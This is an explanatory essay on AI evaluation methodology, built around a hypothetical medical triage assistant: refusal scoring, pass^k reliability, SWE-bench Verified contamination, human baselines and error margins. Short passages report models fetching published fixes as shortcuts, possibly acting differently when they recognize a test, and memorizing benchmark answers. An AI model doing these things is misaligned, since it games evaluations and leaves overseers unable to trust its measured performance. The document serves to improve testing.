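Testers also need a rule for scoring refusals. If the assistant refuses 30 of the 600 messages and gets 540 of the rest right, its score is 90% with refusals counted as wrong and almost 95% with them left out. If the company claims the assistant is useful, it should count refusals as failures, as the main GDPx ranking does. A crash in the tester's own software is different, because it has nothing to do with the product. In Starace's study, a software defect stopped many of Opus's runs. The 28-point gap between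 harnesses excludes those runs, and counting them as wrong shrinks it to 14 points. Starace reran crashed attempts but never wrong answers, because rerunning those would give the model extra chances.

### Repeated runs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two people who send the same message can get different advice. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a model that solved 11 of 15 customer-service tasks and then 13 of the same 15 in an identical rerun.

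Two assistants could each be right 90% of the time in different ways. Assistant A has a 90% chance of being right each time it sees any message. Assistant B is always right about nine messages in ten and always wrong about the rest. The company runs each assistant eight times on every message.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on an average run | 90% | 90% |
| Right on all eight runs | 43% | 90% |
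| Right on at least one of eight | nearly 100% | 90% |

The 43% is 0.9 to the eighth power, which is correct only if the runs are independent and every message is equally hard. The two assistants would look the same in a single run. A's mistakes could affect any user, but B's are easier to deal with because the company can find the messages B always gets wrong and fix those errors or warn users.

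Most real systems fall between A and B. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an early result from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that introduced the all-runs measure. GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single runs and on all eight runs for 25% of tasks. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2%. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) also reports that real runs often depart from the simple formula of raising the single-run average to a power, so the all-runs figure has to be measured with repeated runs.

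Models can rank differently depending on whether a tester measures how often they solve a task at least once, on a single run, or every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, the highest share of any model, but its estimated rate of solving a task 20 times in a row was 17.6%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single runs, at 58.3%, and second on 20 in a row, at an estimated 46.9%. The estimates for 20 in a row run a little high. GPT-5.2's is 11.8%, but it solved only 44 tasks, or 8.7%, on all 20 runs.

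The names for these figures are easy to confuse. Researchers write "pass@k" for success on at least one of k attempts and "pass^k" for success on all of them. A company that reports a high pass@20 hasn't shown that its product is dependable, because one success in 20 attempts is enough to pass. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) traces pass@k to a 2021 paper on writing code and pass^k to τ-bench in 2024.

Success on at least one attempt is the right figure when someone can easily pick out the good answer, as a programmer can by running tests on ten versions of a program. The triage assistant's users can't do that, and each gets only one piece of advice, so the average success rate across runs is the best estimate of the share of users who get good advice. Success on all attempts matters when a system does the same job repeatedly without anyone checking it and a single failure could do serious harm. The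 triage company should report this figure separately for emergencies, because if a message gets the right advice in only seven of eight runs, someone who sends it will eventually get the wrong advice.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency separately from accuracy. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed on a task, the task's consistency is (2*p* − 1)², and the overall score is the average across tasks. Assistant A scores 0.64 and B scores 1. A system that always fails also scores 1, so the consistency score means little without the accuracy.

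One study of 15 models released over two years found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Besides consistency, its overall reliability measure covers how well systems cope with changed conditions and whether they can predict when they are likely to fail. McFadyen and colleagues found more progress. On every benchmark they analyzed except HealthBench, newer models more consistently solved the tasks they could solve at all. Both findings can be true. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time has become more capable, but its consistency on that task has fallen from 1 (it always failed) to 0.

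### Contamination and SWE-bench Verified

A high score is also less impressive if the model had already seen the answers. This contamination is often accidental, because developers train models on web text that includes many benchmarks and their answers. Testers can also expose models to test data. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a review of 255 studies that together exposed about 4.7 million test samples to ChatGPT models within a year. A harness can leak answers too. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* notes that one of τ-bench's official harnesses gives models worked examples that overlap with the test.

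SWE-bench Verified shows how this can ruin a popular test. It consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects and uses hidden tests, as SWE-Bench Pro does. By February 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test, and then stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores for two reasons.

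The first was faulty tasks. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%, and the best models were already close to that score.

The second reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a new option called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the option from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models about each task, for up to 15 turns, to see what they had memorized. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when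 given only a task's ID.

OpenAI concluded that higher scores on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen during training. Testing whether a model can recite answers can prove that it has seen particular tasks, but a model that can't recite an answer may still have learned from it. The test also doesn't show how many points contamination added to a score. Comparing scores on old and new questions gives a rough estimate, provided the new ones are equally hard.

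Evaluators can avoid contamination by keeping the test private, as OpenAI now recommends. But outsiders then can't look for faulty questions, and running the test on a company's servers still reveals the questions to that company. Evaluators can also write new questions after the model's training has ended. This works well until the questions get out and have to be replaced, and scores on the old and new sets may not be comparable.

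Rewriting old questions takes less work than writing new ones, but it can change the right answer. A physician checked the 60 triage cases that Fraile Navarro and colleagues had rewritten in a patient's voice and found that eight had changed in urgency or content. A model that has memorized the original case may also be able to reproduce its answer when the case is reworded.

The triage company can contaminate its own test even if the messages never appear on the web. If its engineers read the messages the assistant got wrong and adjust the instructions until it gets them right, the next score will be too high. The company could let them work with 400 of the 600 messages and withhold the other 200 for the final test, with each group of calls represented in both parts.

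### Shortcuts and recognizing a test

Systems sometimes satisfy a scoring rule without doing the task, as the X-ray model did when it spotted chest drains instead of collapsed lungs. In Liu and Han's early runs, the models could use the web, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off web access. Looking up a fix is good practice for a programmer, but it gives almost no evidence about whether a model could repair a fault that nobody has fixed yet.

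Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, so their scores may not reflect how they perform for users. Fraile Navarro and colleagues provide indirect evidence on how much this matters. When they removed the exam-style instructions from the 60 triage cases without changing the other wording, accuracy went from 81.4% to 80.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. This is only slightly reassuring, because the cases still contained details that patients rarely give, such as exact symptom durations, and the models may still have recognized them as tests. The company can make its test messages as realistic as possible and check whether the assistant gives the same advice to real users with similar symptoms.

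### When the model has already been replaced

Careful studies take time, and AI companies often release newer models before the results are published. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models. The newest model in each was typically 474 days old at publication. Of the 2026 publications whose newest model had a successor Gabashvili could identify, 97% came out after that successor. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the average lag in medicine grew from about four months to eighteen.

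Journals are only partly responsible. Of the journal articles that a newer model had overtaken by publication, 80.6% had already been overtaken when the journal received them. Preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review, typically tested models that were 218 days old, compared with 505 for journal articles.

Researchers also often test models that were not the best available at the time. Gringras and Salahshoor measured the gap with an index of model ability from Epoch AI. The typical paper's model was 10.5 points behind the leader, which is more than the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But they had to estimate many of the test dates, and the gap was only 3.5 points among papers that gave the date. Researchers who record dates may be more careful about choosing models, so the true figure is uncertain. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts nevertheless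 drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A reader may conclude that AI can't diagnose a disease when the study tested one cheap model with its reasoning switched off.

As Gabashvili points out, a newer model doesn't make an older finding false. ChatGPT Health's score from early 2026 is still evidence about that version, but a hospital choosing a product in December shouldn't rely on it. The finding that forcing a model to answer with a letter can change its apparent advice is still useful, because the next tester can check for the same effect. Findings about people also tend to stay useful longer than scores. Patients will probably keep leaving out symptoms whichever model they use, although they may get better at using chatbots with practice.

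If the triage company has saved its messages, settings and marking rules, it can also reuse them to test a new model in days. It should do this before every planned change. It should also rerun a small fixed set of messages every week, because the model behind a name can change without notice. Starace fixed the exact version of most models in the GAIA study, but could not do so for Google's, which was available only as a preview.

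## Comparing the system with people

If the triage assistant gives correct advice on 94% of the nurse line's calls, that could be excellent or worrying, depending on how often nurses are right about the same calls. To find out, the company needs a *human baseline*, the measured performance of specified people on the same test items. A study of a medical program from the 1970s is still a good example of how to build one.

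### MYCIN, a program that chose antibiotics

MYCIN recommended antibiotics for serious infections. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, a study first published in *JAMA* in 1979, compared its choices with physicians' for ten patients with meningitis, a dangerous inflammation around the brain. Doctors often have to treat meningitis before a laboratory has identified the germ, and experts disagree about which drugs to give, so the team couldn't simply mark each prescription against a reference answer.

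A physician who didn't know how MYCIN handled meningitis picked ten difficult and varied cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford then prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The eight were five infectious disease specialists on the faculty, a specialist in training, a junior doctor and a medical student. They could consult any reference book and take as long as they liked. The treatment the hospital had given was the tenth set of prescriptions.

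Eight specialists from other institutions wrote what they would have prescribed and then judged whether each of the ten prescriptions was acceptable. They saw the prescriptions in random order and a standard format, and they didn't know that one prescriber was a computer program. The judges in an earlier study of MYCIN, on blood infections, did know, which is partly why the team found the results hard to interpret.

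| Prescriber | "Acceptable" ratings, out of 80 | Cases where most judges accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| The hospital's actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Junior doctor | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
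| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored 65%, while the five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. Experts therefore rejected other experts' prescriptions almost half the time, and without that baseline MYCIN's score would have looked bad. MYCIN beat the highest-rated specialist by only two ratings out of 80. This suggests that the program did about as well as the best specialist, but ten cases are too few to show that it was better.

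The hospital's own doctors matched MYCIN in two of the three columns by prescribing more drugs. They gave two or three antibiotics in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. A test that counted only missed infections would not have shown this difference.

Doctors never adopted MYCIN for routine care. Yu and colleagues had warned that their study left open whether doctors would accept the program, how it would affect patients, what it would cost and what legal questions it would raise. Later accounts mostly blame practical obstacles, which a higher score on the ten cases would not have removed. MYCIN ran on a large shared computer and couldn't read a hospital's records, so a doctor had to type in answers to its questions, which could take half an hour or more. It was also unclear who would be responsible if the advice was wrong.

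### Which people to compare with

"As good as a nurse" could refer to a new recruit or to the most experienced nurse on the line, so what a comparison measures depends on which people the system is compared with.

| People who take the test | What the company learns |
|---|---|
| Members of the public with a search engine | Whether the assistant chooses better than callers would by themselves |
| Newly trained call handlers | Whether it reaches the standard for starting the job |
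| A random sample of the line's nurses | Whether its advice is as good as what callers get now |
| The line's best nurses | Whether it matches the best individuals |
| A panel of three nurses | Whether it matches several people checking one another |

Whether the assistant outperforms people can depend on whether it is compared with one person or a group. Suppose the assistant is right about 85% of calls and a typical nurse is right about 80%, so the assistant is more accurate than a single nurse. Now suppose three such nurses judge each call independently and the majority decides. All three are right 0.8³, or 51.2%, of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%, of the time. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, which makes it more accurate than the assistant.

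The 89.6% holds only if the nurses make their mistakes independently. Nurses who trained together tend to miss the same things. If one call in ten misleads all three nurses, each must be right on about 89% of the other calls to average 80% overall. The majority is then right on about 87% of all calls. So the company has to measure a panel's performance rather than calculate it from the average nurse's score.

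A company that compares its assistant with the best nurse has to choose that nurse before the test. Suppose 20 nurses, each right 80% of the time, answer 100 messages apiece. Through luck alone, the top scorer will typically get about 87 right. If the company picks the top scorer afterwards, it will be comparing its assistant with a score that overstates that nurse's accuracy by about seven percentage points.

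GPT-4's result on the US bar exam is the best-known example of how a system's reported rank depends on the people it is compared with. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. That percentile was based on people who took the exam in Illinois in February, many of whom were retaking it after failing in July. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024), Eric Martínez checked the percentile and estimated where the same score would rank in other groups.

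| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile, whole exam | GPT-4's percentile, essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test takers | about 90th | |
| July test takers | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time test takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

GPT-4's score was high enough to pass regardless of the comparison group, although Martínez also had doubts about how the original team had marked the essays. The last row matters most to a law firm, because law firms only hire people who have passed. Today's models are far stronger than GPT-4, so these percentiles are out of date, but companies still quote percentiles without saying who the other test takers were.

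### How many people, and under what conditions

Comparing a system with only one person is rarely enough. MYCIN would have led by 2.5 percentage points if its team had recruited only the highest-rated faculty specialist, and by 22.5 points if they had recruited only the lowest-rated one. Both specialized in infectious diseases at the same university.

The triage company could draw 12 nurses at random from the line's staff and give each 150 of the 600 sampled calls, so that three nurses judge every call. If each call takes six minutes to judge, this takes 180 hours of nurses' time. The company can then use these judgments to calculate the average nurse's score, the spread between nurses and the score of a three-person majority. No nurse should get a call that he or she originally answered.

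People taking a test also need a reason to try. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined the human baselines behind claims that AI systems had surpassed people at natural language understanding (NLU). On the SuperGLUE benchmark, the best systems had beaten the human baseline on six of the ten tasks. For one of the six, a reading comprehension task called ReCoRD, researchers had paid online workers an average of $3.60 an hour. On another, MultiRC, people made errors 18.2% of the time on what were effectively yes-or-no questions, and nobody had reported their pay. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay contributed to results like these. They didn't test this, but scores from people paid $3.60 an hour are weak evidence that a system is superhuman.

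Some of the reference answers were also wrong, which lowered people's scores more than systems' scores. One SuperGLUE question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The passage calls shower gel a "perfectly acceptable substitute" for shampoo, yet the reference answer is "true". A careful reader would be marked wrong, but a system trained on many questions from the same source may have learned its quirks and still match the reference answer.

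People and systems should also answer the same items. For most SuperGLUE tasks, people answered only 100 examples, in one case 3% of the number the systems answered. This is a smaller problem than the pay if the 100 were chosen at random, because a random subset gives a fair but rough estimate. Researchers also combined people's answers in different ways. For most tasks they took a majority vote, but for one, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, they averaged individual scores. People still scored higher on that task, 80% to about 77%, and a majority vote might well have widened their lead.

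The time limit and tools given to people should suit the decision the comparison is meant to inform. If nurses on the line have six minutes per call and a reference manual, they should have the same in the test. It is harder to decide whether they should also have a chatbot. A company that wants to know how its assistant compares with people working without AI has to forbid chatbots. But if most of the nurses already check difficult calls with one, a ban would make their service look worse than it is.

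Finally, graders shouldn't know whose work they are marking. The company can put the nurses' and the assistant's advice into one format, as the MYCIN team did, although this removes differences that callers might care about, such as a kind tone. It can check whether the shared format hid the source by asking graders to guess which replies came from the assistant. If half the replies came from each source and graders guess right on 150 of 200, they could usually tell the difference, and any prejudice for or against AI may have affected their marks.

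### Microsoft's MAI-DxO and the lone physician

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study of MAI-DxO, a system that works towards a diagnosis by asking questions and ordering tests. *Science* published the study on October 22. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

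The physicians were generalists working alone. On the complex cases, those who could use textbooks and the internet scored 36%, and those who could not scored 22%, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). In an earlier version of the study, which Microsoft posted in June 2025, 21 physicians from the US and Britain had to work without references and averaged 20%. Many readers objected that real doctors look things up. They were right that references matter, since access to them raised the physicians' score by 14 points, but the lack of references explained only a small part of the gap between the physicians and the system.

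*SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, gives the system under test a short case summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis, such as the patient's age and main complaint. The system can then ask questions or order tests, one step at a time. A program called the gatekeeper answers from the full case report. If the system orders a test that the report doesn't mention, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic result, because replying "not available" would hint that the real doctors hadn't needed the test. When the system commits to a diagnosis, an automated judge scores it from 1 to 5 against the true one, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

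This is much closer to a doctor's work than a multiple-choice exam is, because the system has to decide what to ask. But someone has already described the patient in writing, so nobody has to notice that the patient looks grey or work out that "a bit of a funny turn" means fainting. The invented test results may also mislead a doctor or a system that orders an unusual but sensible test.

The complex cases come from the journal's series of diagnostic puzzles from Massachusetts General Hospital. A generalist who met one of these patients would normally call in specialists, but EconoTimes notes that the study didn't include specialist teams. So the 83% and 36% are good evidence that MAI-DxO could help a lone generalist with a very puzzling patient, which might matter a lot in a remote clinic, but they don't show that it would beat the team at a large hospital.

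Such difficult cases are also rare. Suppose a family doctor sees 1,000 patients, and five of them have a disease this hard to identify. If the study's figures carried over, MAI-DxO would diagnose two or three more of the five correctly (5 × 0.47). If it also ordered a needless biopsy for 2% of the other 995, about 20 patients would have one. The study did estimate the cost of tests, and KSL reports that diagnosis cost less with MAI-DxO than with the physicians. But those savings came from patients who all had an underlying disease, which most people with a headache don't have.

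Three features of the benchmark may have helped the system somewhat. Developers can practise on a separate set of training cases, while a physician may never have worked through a case in this format. The published scores combine the final test cases with validation cases, which developers often use to choose between versions of a system. The journal's cases are published, so some may have been in a model's training data. This is less of a concern for the emergency cases, which come from de-identified hospital records that researchers need permission to use, and MAI-DxO still led by 33 points on those.

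A lead of this size is unlikely to come entirely from the setup. I am much more confident that it holds for simulated diagnosis than for hospital care, because the study included no real patients and so provides no evidence about treatment or health. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft has not given a start date.

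### Forecasting, where later events settle the score

Comparisons of forecasters avoid many arguments about grading. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, asks people and AI systems for the probabilities of future events and scores them when the answers are known. It can compare two forecasts of a yes-or-no event with the formula

gap in points = 100 × ln(probability A gave to what happened ÷ probability B gave to what happened).

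If the people give a bill a 73% chance of passing, the bots (automated forecasters) give it 60%, and it passes, the people score 100 × ln(0.73 ÷ 0.60), or about 20 points, more than the bots on that question. An overconfident forecaster who gives extreme probabilities can lose far more than that on a single question.

Ben Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August. That is like the difference between forecasts of 60.2% and 60%, and Wilson treats it as a statistical tie. The gap was about as small in spring 2026, but a year earlier it had been 20 points. By 2026, the older result was therefore badly out of date as evidence that people forecast better than AI.

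Metaculus chose strong opponents for the bots, professionals who worked as a team. Both sides had ten members, so neither had the advantage of combining more opinions. The organizers of such a contest still have to pick the best bots by their results on other questions, for the same reason that the triage company can't pick its best nurse after the test. The questions were resolved within months, so the tie is little evidence about forecasts for 2040.

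### TasteVal and the best expert attempt

Research is harder to score, because there may be no later event to check the answer against. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures one part of research, the ability to choose useful experiments and learn from the results. It uses eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The person or model being tested describes each experiment, and Claude Opus 4.8 writes and runs the code for everyone, so researchers who code slowly aren't at a disadvantage.

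Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before seeing the task. At least two experts attempted each task under the same limits as the models, which were 40 hours of computing on one specialised chip and 120 hours of elapsed time. The best attempt on each task became the baseline.

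The main measure is how much less computing a model needs than an expert to reach the same result. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with an average of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68 on the seven tasks it didn't refuse, but its interval of 0.76 to 3.81 includes 1, so it is unclear whether it is better than the baseline.

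Using the best of two or three attempts makes the baseline harder to beat, partly because the best attempt is likely to be a lucky one. Each model's figure, by contrast, is an average over six runs per task. Opus 5.5's lead over a typical expert is therefore probably larger than its lead over the baseline. This comparison is much stronger evidence that a model beats experts than the SuperGLUE baselines were.

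The conditions also favored the models in other ways. They could generate unlimited text while planning, because only the experiments counted towards the 40 hours. A 120-hour limit is also easier on a machine than on a person, who has to sleep, unless the clock stops at night. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that they designed the tasks to be easy to check, with quick feedback, and many research problems have neither property. The experts also couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results, although many researchers now would.

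How good the models look depends on the measure as well as the people they are compared with. The leading models' computing multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the expert, regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled only about every 14.6 months. The models' speed at reaching an expert's result is improving much more quickly than their ability to surpass it.

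### Whether the comparison is fair

Human standards can underrate a machine. In one of the three cases where MYCIN didn't get a majority of judges to accept its treatment, it had prescribed penicillin alone. Four of the eight judges chose the same treatment, but the other four wanted a second drug and rejected it, so the case counted against MYCIN. In *TheoPhysEval*, GPT-6 Astra initially lost marks for correct answers because the experts' own solutions contained errors.

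Experts' shared habits can cause the same problem even when no one makes a mistake. Suppose two antibiotics work equally well and doctors in one city nearly always prescribe the first. If local doctors write the reference answers, other local doctors will score well, and a system that picks the second drug will fail every time. The company can reduce this bias by using graders from several places, as Yu and colleagues did, and by letting them accept more than one answer.

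A hospital can also hold the triage assistant to a standard that its own nurse line doesn't meet, for example by comparing it with a panel of professors. Most people who call at two in the morning get one tired nurse or a recorded message, so that is the more relevant comparison if the assistant would replace the nurse line.

Tests can be just as biased toward machines. A nurse on the phone can hear that a caller is out of breath, but a written transcript leaves that out. Tests often cover more facts than any one person needs, but leave out local knowledge that an experienced nurse has, such as which clinic is open on Sundays. People also get bored by their hundredth message and know that no patient will suffer if they rush it, so they may take much less care than they would with a real caller.

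A comparison can't remove every advantage on both sides, and some of those advantages would also exist on the job. A machine that doesn't get tired at the end of a night shift is better in that respect, and a test that gives nurses a rest after every ten calls would hide this. I think the best rule is to copy the conditions of the job as closely as possible, so that each side keeps the strengths it would have there. If the company can't do that, it can at least run the comparison under two sets of conditions, as Microsoft did with and without references, and publish both results.

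Beating a conveniently chosen group of people is not enough to call a system "superhuman". In chess, IBM's Deep Blue played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who was clearly trying to win. Most work has no world champion, so a company that uses the word should say which experts it tested, how it chose them and what resources they could use. If the system beat only generalists working alone, the company should claim only that it was "more accurate than a lone generalist on these cases".

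### What a win leaves open

A good comparison shows which side did better on the items tested, under the test conditions and by the chosen measure. If the items are a random sample of real calls, the result is useful evidence about the average call. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because the worst errors may be too rare to appear in the sample. If the assistant makes a potentially fatal mistake on one call in 2,000, a random sample of 600 calls has about a 74% chance of including no such mistakes (0.9995^600). A line that takes 40,000 calls a year would still have about 20 of them annually.

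Even when error rates are equal, errors can follow different patterns. Suppose nurses and the assistant each miss 10% of emergencies. If different nurses make their mistakes independently, a person with an emergency who calls twice and reaches two different nurses has a 1% chance of getting bad advice both times. If the assistant always misses the same kinds of emergency, asking again doesn't help, and the chance stays at 10%. The company should therefore read the nurses' and the assistant's errors as well as count them. If it found that the assistant had missed twenty heart attacks in women under 50, it could fix the problem or warn users.

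A comparison of scores also can't determine who is responsible for a mistake. A health service can question a nurse, retrain her or report her to a professional regulator. If the assistant gives fatal advice, responsibility might lie with the company that made it, the laboratory that trained the model or the manager who closed the nurse line. A contract or law has to specify who is responsible, and the same would have been true for MYCIN.

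Replacing the nurses would change the service in ways that the test items don't capture. More people may ask for advice if the assistant answers instantly, which could help those who now give up waiting but also send more worried, healthy people to hospital. Nurses also sometimes notice that a caller is afraid of someone in the house, which no test item will check for. If the nurses stay and use the assistant, the results depend on when they follow its advice and when they overrule it, so the separate scores of the nurses and the assistant don't predict how well they would do together.

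## Working out how much of a difference could be chance

If the triage company tested the same assistant on a new sample of 600 calls, the score probably wouldn't be exactly 94% again. Before the company acts on a difference between two scores, it needs to know how large a difference chance alone could produce. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so readers often have to work this out themselves.

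| Source of luck | How it affects the triage test | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Another 600 calls might include more hard ones | More calls |
| Runs | The assistant may word its advice differently next time | More replies to each call |
| Graders | Another doctor might mark more strictly | More graders |
| People in the human baseline | Another 12 nurses might be better or worse | More nurses |

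### The margin of error on one score

The *standard error* is the typical distance between the score on a random sample and the score the system would get on everything the sample came from. If each item is a pass or a fail, the formula is

standard error = √[*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*]

where *p* is the share of items passed and *n* is the number of items. In about 95% of samples, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many items.

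On GDPval, the best model at launch matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time on 220 tasks. If each task counts as one pass or fail, the standard error is √(0.476 × 0.524 ÷ 220), or 3.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 41% to 54%. The model's true rate on tasks like these could therefore be well under half or a little over it.

Experts made nine comparisons per task, so a task's score could be a fraction such as 5/9. Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the pass-or-fail formula tends to give margins that are too wide for fractional scores. Anyone with the task-level results can replace *p* × (1 − *p*) with the variance of the task scores, which is the average squared distance from their mean.

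The triage company sampled 200 calls from each of three groups, so it has to calculate a standard error for each group and combine them using the groups' weights. Its margins of error are about 2.2 points on the overall 94% and 5.5 points on the 80% for ambulance calls. A simple random sample of 600 calls would have given a slightly smaller overall margin, 1.9 points, but it would have included only about 30 ambulance calls, with a margin of about 14 points.

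### Tasks that resemble one another

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. GDPval has five public tasks per occupation, and a model that handles one accounting task well will probably do well on the others. The *design effect* shows how much this increases the variance:

design effect = 1 + (tasks per group − 1) × correlation within a group

The correlation is 0 if the result on one task doesn't help predict the others in its group, and 1 if all the tasks in a group always have the same result. If it is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2, or 1.8, and the margin grows by a factor of √1.8, from 6.6 points to about 8.9. The 220 tasks then give about as much precision as 122 independent ones.

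The effect can be much larger. When Miller accounted for questions sharing a passage, the standard error tripled on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only 10%.

GDPval's margin of error needs widening to 8.9 points if the claim uses the 44 occupations to represent computer work in general. If the claim covers only those 44, the choice of occupations adds no chance variation, and the margin is about 5.9 points.

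*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, draws a similar distinction for questions. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the exact questions in a test, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on all questions like them. Two models can clearly differ in benchmark accuracy without clearly differing in generalized accuracy.

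Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on 89 computer tasks, reports intervals that reflect only how much scores change when the same tasks are run again. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that these intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking, while wider intervals that also allowed for the choice of tasks and harness separated none. Few people need those exact 89 tasks done, so the wider intervals are the better guide for most readers.

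### Why extra graders can't replace extra tasks

GDPval has nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model. Putting 1,980 into the formula gives a margin of 2.2 points, which is far too small. Asking nine experts about a model's stage plan for a touring band makes the score on that task more reliable, but provides no evidence about how the model would do on other audio work.

The variance of the average score has two parts:

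variance of the score = variance between tasks ÷ *n* + variance within a task ÷ (*n* × *K*)

*K* is the number of times the model attempts each task, with each attempt marked separately. Raising *K* shrinks only the second part. In Miller's example, a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. With 220 tasks, the margins would be as follows.

| Attempts per task | Margin, percentage points |
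|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 4.7 |
| 9 | 4.2 |
| Unlimited | 3.8 |

Four attempts at each of 220 tasks would give a margin of 4.7 points. One attempt at each of 440 tasks would give the same margin with half as many attempts in total. Repeating tasks is still worthwhile when new ones are expensive to write.

Adding more tasks doesn't correct an error that affects every score, such as an automated grader being too lenient. Messing simulated this with data from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote between two models' replies. One automated grader with one set of instructions scored the replies, and the target was the average across three graders and five sets of instructions. With 2,000 matches, the 95% intervals contained the target only 78% of the time, less often than with 100 matches, because the extra matches had narrowed the intervals around the wrong number.

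*CyclicJudge* (2026) found that differences between automated graders made up more than 94% of the variance on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, at the usual settings. Averaging several graders' scores reduces this variation, but not any bias the graders share.

The nurses in the human baseline are a sample too. Suppose a nurse's accuracy typically differs from the average by six points. With 12 nurses, this alone adds a standard error of 6 ÷ √12, or 1.7 points, and a margin of error of about 3.4 points, however many calls each nurse judges. *LearnLM* (2024), a study of Google's AI tutor, had the same experts assess each system several times. It used a statistical model that allowed for these repeated assessments, because treating every judgment as independent would have understated the uncertainty.

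### Comparing two systems item by item

Suppose the company tests an old and a new version of its assistant on the same 600 messages, counting every message equally.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 535 | 5 | 540 |
| Old version wrong | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 555 | 45 | 600 |

The old version scores 90% (interval 87.6% to 92.4%), and the new one scores 92.5% (interval 90.4% to 94.6%). The overlap between these intervals is not enough to tell whether the improvement could be luck.

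But both versions faced the same hard messages, so that part of the luck cancels out. The company should score each message +1 if only the new version got it right, −1 if only the old one did, and 0 otherwise. The average of these differences is 2.5 points, and its standard error is

paired standard error = √(variance of the differences ÷ *n*)

The standard error is 0.83 points, so the interval for the improvement is 0.9 to 4.1 points, which excludes zero. If the company had ignored the pairing, it would have got a standard error of 1.6 points and an interval from −0.7 to 5.7. Only the 25 messages on which the versions disagree show which is better, and the new version won 20 of them.

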